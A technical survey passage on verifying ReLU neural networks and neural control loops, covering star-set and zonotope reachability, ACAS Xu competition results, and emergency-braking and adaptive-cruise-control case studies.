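With 300 hidden neurons, the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ stars, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For φ3, Tran and colleagues counted far fewer, from 88 on N₅₇ to 70,631 (about 2¹⁶) on N₁₁.

One reason is that φ3 covers a small part of the input space. Many neurons never change sign over a small box, so they cause no splits.

The small number of inputs matters too. The 50 neurons in the first layer can cut the five-dimensional box into at most

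1 + 50 + C(50, 2) + C(50, 3) + C(50, 4) + C(50, 5) = 2,369,936

pieces, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 50 neurons. Nearly all of the 10¹⁵ or so sign patterns are therefore impossible whatever the weights are. The pieces that reach the later layers are smaller, and a typical neuron there has the same sign throughout most of them.

A larger input region weakens both effects. φ2 covers a much larger region, so its star counts and running times are higher. Antal and colleagues' own implementation of the exact method, run on φ2, did not finish within 48 hours on three networks.

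Running time also varies widely between networks. N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₃₂ together took 788 of NNV's 1,371 seconds on φ3, while N₅₇ took less than two seconds.

### Cheaper bounds

The exact algorithm splits a star when a neuron's input changes sign on it. Solving two linear programs per neuron would detect this, but with 300 neurons and 70,631 stars, that could require up to 42 million linear programs, most of them avoidable.

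NNV first bounds each neuron's input using the separate ranges of the weights. Suppose a star has two weights between −1 and 1, and an earlier split has added α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0. One neuron receives α₁ + 0.5α₂ + 2. The separate ranges put this between 0.5 and 3.5, so the neuron is active and NNV does not need a linear program. Another neuron receives α₁ + α₂ + 0.5. The separate ranges put this between −1.5 and 2.5, so its sign is still unknown. A linear program that includes the added inequality finds a minimum of 0.5, so this neuron is active too. At worst, the quick estimate adds computing time. It never causes a wrong split, because the algorithm solves the linear program whenever the estimate is inconclusive.

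The 2020 paper gives no separate figure for this step. A rough indication is that the exact algorithm's lead over Reluplex was about the same in 2019 and 2020, at 18.9 and 20.7 times, although the number of cores fell from 90 to four. Some of that must be due to the different sets of tests and to poor use of the 90 cores. (The two papers' results for single networks are no help, because their labels do not match. The Reluplex time of 653 seconds belongs to N₂₈ in one paper and to N₂₂ in the other.)

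*Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) pairs every star with a zonotope that contains it and passes both through the layers. At each neuron, the algorithm first computes the zonotope's range, which takes only a sum of absolute values. If this range lies on one side of zero, the star's range does too, and the algorithm doesn't need to solve a linear program. The paper reports speedups over Reluplex of 20 to 1,400 times, compared with 4 to 62 times in the 2019 tests. The newer figures are for the whole approach, including relaxed analysis, so it is unclear how much of the speedup comes from the zonotopes.

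Neither technique changes the number of stars in an exact analysis. They only make each star cheaper.

### Following one star at a time

Running the analysis in parallel does not reduce the number of stars either, but it does save time. The analysis of N₂₈ ran 9.8 times faster on ten cores, but only 25 times faster on 90. The 2019 algorithm finishes one layer for all stars before it begins the next. Early layers have few stars to divide among the cores, and at the end of every layer the other cores sit idle until the slowest one finishes. These two effects probably explain much of the lost efficiency.

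Working layer by layer also uses a lot of memory, since it keeps all the stars in memory at once. In an image-classification test in the 2019 paper, the exact method produced too many sets and ran out of memory.

Geometric path enumeration, which Stanley Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues improved in 2020, follows one star at a time through the network. When a neuron splits the star, the algorithm sets one half aside and continues with the other until it reaches the output. There it checks the star against the unsafe set, discards it, and returns to the half it set aside most recently. A path through an ACAS Xu network has at most 300 splits, so at most 300 stars are waiting at any time, whereas the layer-by-layer method ends with 70,631 stars in memory on N₁₁.

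The algorithm can stop at the first violation it finds, but it must visit every star to prove that the requirement holds. Stopping early accounts for much of the difference in running time for requirement φ2 on network N₁₆, where nnenum took 1.6 seconds and NNV's exhaustive search took almost four hours, although the two tools also differ in other ways. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) extends the method to checking whether two networks behave alike.

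### Splitting only where the relaxation fails

nnenum, which Bak built on path enumeration, also reduces the number of stars. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe it as using several levels of abstraction without giving up completeness. In outline it is a form of branch and bound:

1. Take the current star and push it through the remaining layers with a cheap relaxation, such as zonotopes.
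2. If the enclosure does not meet the unsafe set, close the branch.
3. If it does meet the unsafe set, try a tighter and slower relaxation.
4. If that fails as well, split the star at an unstable neuron and treat each half in the same way.

Every split fixes a neuron's sign and narrows the ranges of the neurons after it, so the relaxations tighten as the search goes deeper. In the worst case, the search fixes every sign, which makes the analysis exact.

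The hardest φ3 case shows how much time this can save. In 2020, NNV's exact method took 399 seconds on N₁₁. In this year's verification competition, nnenum proved φ3 for the same network in 2.4 seconds. The competition results list test cases only by number, so matching this one to N₁₁ assumes that they follow the order of the networks, but the three φ3 violations appear where that order would put them. nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors and NNV on only four cores. If all of them were busy throughout, nnenum used about 156 processor-seconds and NNV nearly 1,600.

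### ACAS Xu in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 cases: properties φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, and six more properties on one network each. The first attempts at these cases took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds per case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools, including these:

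| Tool | Main method | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 186 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting, on a GPU | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes and stars with splitting | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting, on a GPU | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| nnenum | stars and relaxations with splitting | 139 | 44 | 183 |
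| NNV | relaxed stars, then exact stars | 130 | 47 | 177 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 54 | 38 | 92 |

The benchmark is essentially solved. α,β-CROWN, which bounds each neuron by linear functions much as DeepPoly does, finished most proofs in a few seconds. On one of the hardest cases, for φ2, it took 13 seconds, while nnenum took 67 seconds.

SuperSimple is a basic tool that its author entered as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the requirement with a relaxation over the whole input box. It found 54 proofs out of 139, which suggests how much relaxation can prove without splitting.

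Zonotope methods have improved the most. In 2020 they proved φ3 on only two of 45 networks, and in 2026 two tools based on them solved 184 and 186 of the 186 cases. The improvement comes from splitting the input box. The 2020 test pushed the whole box through the network in one pass, whereas CORA and PyRAT can cut it into many small pieces, on which few neurons are unstable and the parallelograms add little error. Because each piece needs no linear programs, CORA can process large batches of them at once on a graphics processor. Splitting works well here because the input box has only five dimensions. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving every side just once would produce too many pieces to analyze.

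NNV starts with random simulations, which may be why it found all 47 violations. It then tries relaxed stars, stars with the zonotope filter and finally, where possible, exact stars, all on ordinary processors. It ran out of time on nine of the proofs, including φ3 on N₁₁.

nnenum's score suffered from one answer that the organisers judged wrong or without a valid counterexample. The penalty cancelled out 15 correct answers. The rules on counterexamples became stricter this year: the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of standard software. A violation that holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claims a proof. Such borderline cases arise because verifiers usually reason about real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones.

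Across all the benchmarks in the main track, most of which involve larger networks than ACAS Xu, NNV came fifth, CORA sixth and nnenum eleventh. In 2025 nnenum came sixth of seven. This year's runner-up, Vibecheck, comes from the same research group at Stony Brook University as nnenum. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

Organisers and researchers have begun to make ACAS Xu harder to verify. The ReluSplitter tool rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are unstable but its outputs stay the same, and the competition now includes ACAS Xu networks rewritten this way. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks also appeared in 2026. On one, isomorphic_acasxu, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 cases, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

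The competition rewards a correct verdict on one network, and a tool can reach that verdict without computing the set of possible outputs. In a control loop, the outputs are commands to a plant, and the analysis of the next control period has to start from the states those commands lead to. A verifier for the loop therefore has to compute and keep the output sets that the fastest tools avoid building, and the weights that connect each command to the state that caused it.

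## Emergency braking with a linear vehicle model: the exact loop

A car approaches a stationary vehicle, and a neural network decides how hard to brake. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses star sets to analyse this loop. The vehicle model is linear and the networks are piecewise affine, so an algorithm can compute the exact reachable set at every control step. With a nonlinear vehicle model, the reachable sets would generally be curved, and star sets could not represent them exactly.

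### The car, its two networks and the requirement

The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The control period Δt is 1/15 of a second, and over one period the model changes the state to

d⁺ = d − Δt·v,  v⁺ = v + Δt·u,

where u is the acceleration, which is negative during braking. In matrix form this is x⁺ = Ax + Bu with x = (d, v). The model ignores the effect of u on the distance within a single period. At full braking this makes the car appear about 3 centimetres too close per step, which errs on the safe side.

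Two networks in series compute the acceleration u. The first, the controller, takes d and v as inputs, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons, and outputs a brake command between 0 and 1. The second has 80 neurons and converts the brake command and the current speed into u.

Tran and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning on 1,000 runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. In each run, the car started about 100 metres from the obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h. They penalised the controller for colliding and for stopping too early. In one run after training, the car started 97.3 metres away at 25.55 m/s and stopped 128 steps later, 1.88 metres from the obstacle.

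The safety requirement is that the time to collision must always be longer than the time the car needs to stop under full braking. The time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept its present acceleration. The stopping time is about v/12.5 seconds, so at 25 m/s, full braking takes about 2 seconds and v²/25 = 25 metres. A car that is not braking has a time to collision of d/v, so the requirement becomes d > v²/12.5, or twice the full-braking distance. If the present braking would stop the car before the obstacle, the time to collision is infinite, so Tran and colleagues use its inverse, which is then zero.

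### State and command share their weights

Suppose a star describes the possible states at one step: x = c + Vα, where the weights α satisfy a predicate P. The exact network analysis splits this star into pieces. On piece j, the command is also an affine function of α, so u = c_j + V_jα, and the predicate P_j contains P together with the inequalities from the splits. Substituting both formulas into the plant equation gives

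x⁺ = A(c + Vα) + B(c_j + V_jα) = (Ac + Bc_j) + (AV + BV_j)α.

This is again a star. Its predicate P_j selects exactly the states that receive this command, so no state is paired with another state's command.

A plant with a single number as its state shows what this is worth. Let x⁺ = x + u, let u = −0.5·max(0, x), and let x start in [−1, 1]. As a star, x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The neuron splits it in two:

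- Where α ≥ 0, the command is u = −0.5α, so x⁺ = 0.5α, which covers [0, 0.5].
- Where α ≤ 0, the command is u = 0, so x⁺ = α, which covers [−1, 0].

Together the two stars give the exact answer, [−1, 0.5]. An analysis that treats x and u as independent adds the command range [−0.5, 0] to the state range [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1]. After K steps, the stars give [−1, 2^−K], while the independent analysis gives [−1 − K/2, 1]. After ten steps, these ranges are roughly [−1, 0.001] and [−6, 1]. The independent analysis therefore makes the controller appear to drive the system away from zero, although it moves every positive state towards zero.

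The range [−0.5, 0] for the command was exact, so a better network verifier would not have helped. All of the error arose when the command was passed to the plant. Tran and colleagues attribute the weakness of the polytope-based method in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) to this step. That method can compute the exact set of commands, but it does not record which command belongs to which state.

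The braking loop can also lose the relation between variables at the second network, which takes both the brake command and the speed as input. Stars keep this relation because the algorithm puts the rows for the brake command and the speed into one centre and one basis, over the same α. If it used separate polytopes or intervals, it would have to allow every combination of the two.

Shared weights also work between samples. In a continuous linear system ẋ = Ax, a star with centre c and basis vectors v_i becomes, after time t, a star with centre e^{At}c, basis vectors e^{At}v_i and the same predicate (*Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems*, 2021). The same rule covers a held command if one adds it to the state as a constant variable. The resulting star is exact at any chosen instant, but covering all instants at once still requires a flowpipe.

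### Up to 2^(NK) stars

Each piece becomes a starting star for the next step, and the network may split it again. With N neurons, one step can turn one star into 2^N stars, so K steps can produce 2^(NK) stars.

A construction in *BernBRS* (2026) explains this bound. It rewrites K steps of a control loop as one deep network. A linear plant step is an affine map, so it merges with the first layer of the controller's next evaluation, and extra neurons copy the state past the controller. *BernBRS* does this for networks with polynomial activation functions, but the same merging works for ReLU. In the worst case, K steps of a loop with N neurons are then as hard to analyze as one network with NK neurons. For the braking system, with 160 hidden neurons and 50 steps, the bound is 2^8000.

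In the scalar example the bound is 2^K, but the number of stars stays at two. After the first step, one star lies at or above zero and the other at or below it, so neither needs splitting again. Splitting them anyway would only add pieces that are empty except for the point x = 0. Dropping empty stars is therefore the way to limit growth that takes the least computation. NNV avoids creating most of them by computing each neuron's input range before it splits.

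The braking system has only two state variables, so the stars in the exact analysis never have more than two weights, however many steps it covers. Only the list of inequalities gets longer. As the car approaches the obstacle, a small set takes only a few steps to cross the line where a neuron's input changes sign, and the pieces that have crossed it don't need to be split there again.

The weights are still those of the starting set, so NNV's exact analysis can also trace a violation at step 50 back to all the starting states that lead to it, as Tran and colleagues note. The method is the same as for the layers of a single network.

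### One box per step

When there are too many stars, the algorithm can replace them with one set that contains them all. NNV's approximate method uses the interval hull, the smallest box around the stars. The convex hull, the smallest convex set around them, would be tighter but takes a lot of computation. Finding the box takes two linear programs per coordinate and star. The box is then the only starting set for the next step.

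The box discards the relationships between the state variables. Take a vehicle whose position p and velocity v both start in [−1, 1], with

p⁺ = p + v,  v⁺ = v − max(0, p + v).

A vehicle that starts at (1, 1) moves to position 2, and the controller changes its velocity to −1. No other starting state leads to position 2, so that position occurs only with velocity −1. The box around the reachable set, [−2, 2] × [−1, 1], also contains position 2 with velocity 1. After the second step, the exact range of positions is [−3, 1], while the box method gives [−3, 3]. If positions of 2.5 and above are unsafe, only the exact method proves safety over these two steps.

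This loss is smaller than the polytope method's. The new box has fresh weights, and the network's commands during the next step are functions of those weights, so state and command remain linked within each step. But the new weights are not linked to the original starting states, so we can no longer trace a violation back to them.

Some methods fall between using one box and keeping all the stars. The algorithm in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) keeps the number of sets below a user-chosen threshold. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between computing time and tightness for methods that relax the neurons instead of splitting. These methods can enclose the states one step at a time or bound T copies of the loop in a single calculation. According to *ReachLipBnB* (2022), almost all approaches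 over-approximate step by step because exact sets take too much computation even for simple systems.

### Fifty steps of braking

Tran and colleagues analysed a small starting box, with distances from 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, on an ordinary computer with four cores. Running times were as follows:

| Steps | Exact stars | One box per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 s | 10 s |
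| 10 | 32 s | 21 s |
| 20 | 163 s | 43 s |
| 30 | 400 s | 64 s |
| 40 | 532 s | 83 s |
| 50 | 831 s | 104 s |

The box method took about two seconds per step throughout. The exact method took 2.5 seconds per step at the beginning and about 30 seconds per step in the last ten steps. A plot by Tran and colleagues shows that the number of stars grows, but the twelvefold increase in time per step is far smaller than in the worst case, where the work would multiply at every step.

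The box method lost almost no precision. Its limits on distance and speed matched the exact ones almost perfectly for 45 steps and differed very slightly in the last five. The system probably explains much of this. If a car brakes at a fixed rate, the closest position always belongs to the car that started closest and fastest, and the box leaves that extreme case unchanged. The box loses precision when the command depends strongly on the state, as in the example above, but here the braking command may hardly vary over half a metre of distance. A larger starting set or a more abrupt controller could increase the loss.

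The polytope and interval methods failed on the same problem. Their enclosures became too large to be useful after only two steps.

To check the requirement, Tran and colleagues took the ranges of distance, speed and acceleration from the reachable sets and computed the largest inverse time to collision possible within them. The requirement held for 60 steps. This calculation again ignores relationships between the variables, since the smallest distance and the highest speed need not occur together, so the result can be "uncertain" even when the reachable sets are exact.

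Sixty steps cover four seconds, but the car took 8.5 seconds to stop in the run described above. The proof therefore shows that full braking could still prevent a collision at any point in the first four seconds, but not that the controller will go on to brake hard enough. Tran and colleagues justify the horizon by requiring it to be at least as long as a full-braking stop, which takes about 30 steps at this speed. This controller brakes much more gently, averaging 3 m/s² in that run, about a quarter of full braking.

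### The search for the critical speed

Tran and colleagues also searched for the highest safe starting speed. Running the loop backwards from a collision is generally intractable, so they searched forwards. They divided the distances from 10 to 100 metres into nine ranges. For each range, they began with a speed they could prove safe, then kept raising it by a fixed amount and repeating the 50-step analysis until it no longer returned "safe". The last column below gives 5√d, the highest speed from which full braking could stop the car in time if it started at the near end of the range, d.

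| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe | Limit under full braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 20–30 m | 7 m/s | 22 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 40–50 m | 10 m/s | 32 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 60–70 m | 19 m/s | 39 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 42 m/s |
| 80–90 m | 24 m/s | 45 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

The paper overstates the result by describing it as the entire region of safe starting conditions. The search ends when safety becomes uncertain, so each reported speed is a lower bound on the true limit. Some of the gap to full braking must come from the controller's gentle braking, but some may come from the analysis. It used starting ranges ten metres wide and combined the worst distance with the worst speed. Simulations just above each reported speed could have separated the two causes.

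In the table, the limit for the farthest range is 26 m/s (94 km/h), but training runs began at up to 100 km/h. The proof does not cover the upper half of the speeds the controller was trained for.

The braking system is still awkward to analyze with these tools. NNV includes it as a tutorial example, but according to verivital's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, the script needs its own control loop because the system contains several networks. StarV handles a loop with one network quickly, taking 29 seconds for 50 steps of cruise control with a linear plant. But Tran and colleagues leave systems of several interacting networks to future work, since StarV would have to track how the sets passed between networks depend on one another.

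### An underwater vehicle

In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues applied the box method to a larger linear plant, an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and has to avoid obstacles. Software fitted the vehicle's model to recorded manoeuvres, and the model's eight state variables have no direct physical meaning. Three ReLU networks, with 184 hidden neurons in total, compute the next command from the vehicle's position. One imitates the sonar, one is the controller, and one converts the controller's output into a heading change and a speed. The analysis computes the output sets of all three exactly and then encloses the vehicle's states in one box per step.

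The vehicle had to stay more than 2 metres from the centre of an obstacle one metre wide. In three of four scenarios, the analysis proved that it would do so until it had passed the obstacle, which took 24 to 30 seconds. In the fourth, the vehicle started 17 metres from the obstacle, heading towards it. The analysis of this scenario was inconclusive because the enclosure reached the forbidden zone after 11 seconds.

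In the inconclusive scenario, the printed starting interval for the first state variable runs from −0.0443 to +0.0441. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, because the starting sets otherwise allow each variable to vary by only 0.0001 in either direction. If the program contained the same error, the interval was more than 400 times too wide, which might by itself explain the inconclusive result.

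The proofs also apply only to the fitted model, whose path differed from the simulator's by 0.6 metres on average. The vehicle is 2 metres long. If its position refers to its centre, its nose could be as little as 0.3 metres from a corner of the obstacle when the centres are 2 metres apart. A path that only just meets the requirement in the model could therefore end in a collision in the simulator.

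## Adaptive cruise control: passing sets between network and nonlinear vehicle

Adaptive cruise control, where a neural network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car, is a common test case for verifying a network together with a nonlinear plant. Air drag grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle model that includes it is nonlinear, and star sets are no longer exact for it. A verifier therefore needs a separate algorithm for the plant, and that algorithm has to exchange sets with the network analysis in every control period.

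### Two cars and a safe distance

Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, with

ẋ = v,  v̇ = γ,  γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − μv².

Here a is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, and μ = 0.0001 is the drag coefficient. The car responds to a new command with a lag of about half a second. The two cars together have six state variables.

The controller that Tran and colleagues analysed with NNV in 2020 has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons and a control period of 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the driver's chosen speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. In the test, the lead car suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, or 50 control periods, the following car (the "ego" car) must satisfy

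x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego.

At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 metres, so a car can break this rule and still be far from a collision.

The rule is a linear inequality in the state, so a verifier can check it on a star with one linear program that minimises x_lead − x_ego − 1.4·v_ego. The braking study combined separate ranges instead.

### One control period in NNV

NNV analyses the network itself and uses CORA for the cars. One control period goes as follows:

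1. NNV starts with a star that contains all possible states. An affine map turns it into a star of controller inputs.
2. NNV propagates this star through the network. The result is one star of possible commands if it relaxes the neurons, or several if it splits.
3. CORA's algorithm for nonlinear plants works with zonotopes, so NNV encloses the stars in zonotopes.
4. CORA computes a flowpipe for the next 0.1 seconds, during which the command stays constant.
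5. The last zonotope of the flowpipe contains every state at the next sampling time. A zonotope is also a star, so NNV can use it directly as the next starting set.

For step 3, *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions linear programming as a way to turn a star into a zonotope. The simplest version finds the range of each coordinate and uses the resulting box as the zonotope.

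In NNV's *Control Systems* tutorial, CORA divides each control period into ten steps of 0.01 seconds, for 500 plant steps in total. The tutorial's script subtracts the two positions in the wrong order, so the distance is negative. The safety check requires a distance of only 10 metres, but because of this error it would report a possible violation even at the start.

### Inside the plant step

CORA first approximates the plant by a linear one. For the drag term, it can pick a speed v\* in the middle of the current set and write

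v² = v\*² + 2v\*(v − v\*) + (v − v\*)².

The first two terms are affine in v and go into the linear model. The last term is the remainder. If every speed in the set is within r of v\*, the remainder lies between 0 and r², and the algorithm treats it as a disturbance that can take any value in that range.

This reasoning is slightly circular, because the speeds during the step depend on the disturbance and the bound on the disturbance depends on the speeds. The usual solution is to guess a bound, compute the step, and check that the disturbance at the resulting speeds stays within the bound. If it does not, the algorithm tries a larger bound. NNV's user guide *Neural Network Control Systems* also lists a setting for the largest acceptable error, which is 0.001 in its example.

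For these cars, the remainder changes a car's position by at most half a millimetre over five seconds if all speeds are within 1 m/s of v\*. Nearly all the error in the analysis must therefore come from the network and from the exchange of sets.

The algorithm next moves the zonotope forward by one step of length h. As with stars and linear plants, it multiplies the centre and generators by the matrix e^{Ah}. It computes this matrix from the first few terms of its power series (four in NNV's tutorial) and adds a bound on the omitted terms. It also adds the effects of the command and the disturbance.

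This gives the states at the end of the step, but the car could break the rule partway through. The convex hull of the starting and final sets approximates the states over the whole step, but it can miss some because trajectories curve. When a car brakes at a constant 5 m/s², its state strays from the straight line between its starting and final states by up to 5h²/8 metres in position, which is 6 millimetres for a step of 0.1 seconds and 0.06 millimetres for a step of 0.01 seconds. The algorithm encloses the hull in a zonotope and enlarges the zonotope by a bound on this deviation. Shorter steps need less enlargement, which is why CORA takes several per control period even though the command changes only once.

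Every step also adds generators to the zonotope, and after hundreds of steps they would slow the computation. Order reduction replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. NNV's tutorial limits the order, which is the number of generators per dimension, to 20, or 120 generators for six state variables.

A widely used method, which Antoine Girard published in 2005, keeps the generators that matter most and puts a box around the sum of the rest. Take a zonotope with the generators

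(2, 1), (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, −0.2), (0.1, 0.1).

The method keeps (2, 1) and replaces the three short generators with (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), whose nonzero entries are the sums of the absolute values of the short generators' entries in each coordinate. The coordinates still range over ±2.4 and ±1.4 around the centre, but the area almost doubles, from 2.76 to 5.44, because the new generators allow combinations of coordinates that the original ones did not.

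### What the exchange of sets loses

The cruise controller outputs a single number, so its possible commands form an interval, which a zonotope can represent exactly. But the interval does not preserve which state leads to which command, so the plant analysis has to pair every state with every command. The same loss of dependency weakened the polytope method on the braking system.

Enclosing the state in a box causes a different loss. If a plant rotates its two state variables by 45 degrees per control period, a square of starting states keeps its size and returns to its original position after eight periods. But if the algorithm puts an upright box around the set in every period, the box's sides grow by a factor of √2 each time and are 16 times too long after eight periods. This growth, known as the wrapping effect, happens even without a controller.

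In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) attribute the poor precision of chained tools to such losses. Both the network analyser and the plant analyser can be precise, but every exchange between them discards some dependencies, and the errors accumulate from period to period.

### Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant

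Schilling and colleagues use zonotopes for the network, enclosing the graph of each ReLU in a parallelogram as DeepZ does, and Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model has a polynomial and an error interval for each coordinate, and the polynomial variables range over [−1, 1]. Taylor models can represent curved sets, so they suit nonlinear differential equations, but they generally cannot be converted exactly to zonotopes.

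The paper's example is the Taylor model

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²,

p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂².

The constant and linear terms already describe a zonotope. Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, which is the same as 0.3 ± 0.3. Moving 0.3 into the centre and giving each coordinate a generator of length 0.3 produces a zonotope with centre (2, 1.5) and generators

(−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3).

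Schilling and colleagues call this a structured zonotope. It has two generators per dimension, and half of them form a box. It converts back to a Taylor model exactly, with the box becoming the error interval and the other generators becoming the linear terms. The zonotope loses the curvature of the original set but keeps the linear relation between the coordinates, which a box around the whole set would also lose.

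At each sampling time, the algorithm converts a copy of the state's Taylor model into a structured zonotope and passes it through the network. Order reduction turns the output into another structured zonotope, which the algorithm converts into a Taylor model of the commands. It then joins this to the original Taylor model of the state, which still has its curvature and all the relations between the state variables because only the copy was converted. For the plant step, the algorithm treats each command as an extra state variable whose derivative is zero.

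This largely prevents the wrapping effect, but the commands' Taylor model has its own variables, so the link between state and command is weaker. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023), the structured zonotopes reduce dependency loss. The paper's own method, for discrete-time plants, labels every generator with a symbol and keeps the symbols throughout the loop, so that the state and the command can share them. Limiting the number of symbols keeps the computation manageable.

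Schilling and colleagues implemented their algorithm in JuliaReach and tested it on a laptop, using problems from the 2021 competition. They compared it with Sherlock, which approximates the network with a polynomial and so never has to switch between set types.

| Problem | State variables | Commands | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 526 s | 93 s |
| Cart with rotating arm | 4 | 1 | 30 s | 2,040 s |
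| Cruise control | 6 | 1 | 4 s | 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | failed after 6 s | 4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | failed after 169 s | 29 s |

Sherlock has to repeat its analysis for every command, which makes it slow or imprecise on systems with several commands. In these tests, JuliaReach was weakest in its zonotope analysis of the network, which was so coarse on the cart that the starting set had to be split into many small boxes.

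In the unicycle problem, a controller with 500 neurons has to steer a wheel into a small target region within ten seconds. Simulations reach the region only at the last moment, so the enclosure has to be very tight. JuliaReach needed 24 starting boxes and took about four seconds on each. NNV ran out of memory, and its enclosure grew quickly in the partial results.

Sherlock requires a ReLU in the output layer, so Schilling and colleagues changed the controllers of the last four problems in the table, including cruise control. The changed controllers do not meet the original requirements, and the comparison for them covers only speed and precision. With the original controllers, JuliaReach was the first tool to solve all the problems in the competition.

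Newer tools preserve more of the link between state and command. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to control loops, bounds each command above and below with linear functions of the network's inputs, then combines these functions with the state's Taylor model. If every neuron is stable, the functions match the network exactly and preserve the link in full. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) takes the same approach, using Taylor models for both the controller and the plant.

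A mistake in a conversion could also invalidate the proof. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) derives the conversion from a Taylor model to a zonotope as a rule in a formal logic, so that it becomes part of a formal proof.

### Six cases, with and without drag

In the 2020 test, the lead car starts 59 to 62 metres ahead of the ego car, which is travelling at 30 to 30.5 m/s, and brakes with a command of −5 m/s². Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's starting speeds into six ranges and analysed each range twice. For the linear model, they set μ to zero and computed the states only at the sampling times.

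| Lead car's starting speed | Linear model | Time | Model with drag | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–30 m/s | safe | 10 s | unsafe | 347 s |
| 28–29 m/s | safe | 9 s | unsafe | 278 s |
| 27–28 m/s | safe | 10 s | unsafe | 290 s |
| 26–27 m/s | unsafe | 18 s | unsafe | 316 s |
| 25–26 m/s | unsafe | 19 s | unsafe | 306 s |
| 24–25 m/s | unsafe | 18 s | unsafe | 372 s |

NNV reports "unsafe" here only if one of its random simulations violates the rule, so a loose enclosure cannot explain these verdicts. With the linear model, an ego car that copied the lead car's braking would satisfy the rule in all six cases, with at least 3.7 metres to spare. So in the three cases that fail without drag, the controller must be braking too little or too late.

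Tran and colleagues call the results with drag surprising. They explain that the controller was trained on the linear model and performs much worse when the model includes a little friction. They take this as a warning about controllers trained in simulation, which never matches the real system perfectly.

The warning is reasonable, but the drag seems too small to explain the results. At 30 m/s, it slows a car by 0.045 m/s², which shortens the distance it travels in five seconds by less than half a metre. Drag also slows both cars, the faster one slightly more, so as long as the ego car is faster, the same commands would leave it with a slightly larger gap than without drag. Drag could turn three safe cases into unsafe ones only if the controller reacted very strongly to tiny changes in its inputs. Alternatively, the two programs may have differed in some other way. Repeating the simulations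 in the nonlinear program with μ = 0 would show which explanation is right.

### The competition's easier scenario

This year's competition uses the same equations and the same size of controller, but a different scenario:

| | 2020 test | 2026 competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead car's braking command | −5 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| Lead car's starting speed | 24–30 m/s | 32–32.2 m/s |
| Ego car's starting speed | 30–30.5 m/s | 30–30.2 m/s |
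| Starting distance | 59–62 m | 79–100 m |

Sasaki and colleagues report that all four tools in the competition verified the rule. CORA, using polynomial zonotopes, took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach took 2.9 seconds and JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, took 0.12 seconds, but for continuous feedback without the hold. NNV did not take part this year.

These verdicts do not conflict with those from 2020, because the lead car now brakes much more gently and starts farther ahead. NNV had already verified this scenario, with drag, in 2019. Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's starting positions into ten ranges of two metres and proved the rule for each, again with a controller of five layers of 20 neurons. The ten proofs took 3,052 seconds in total. CORA now covers all the starting positions almost 1,000 times faster. The computers differ, but most of the improvement must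 come from the algorithms.

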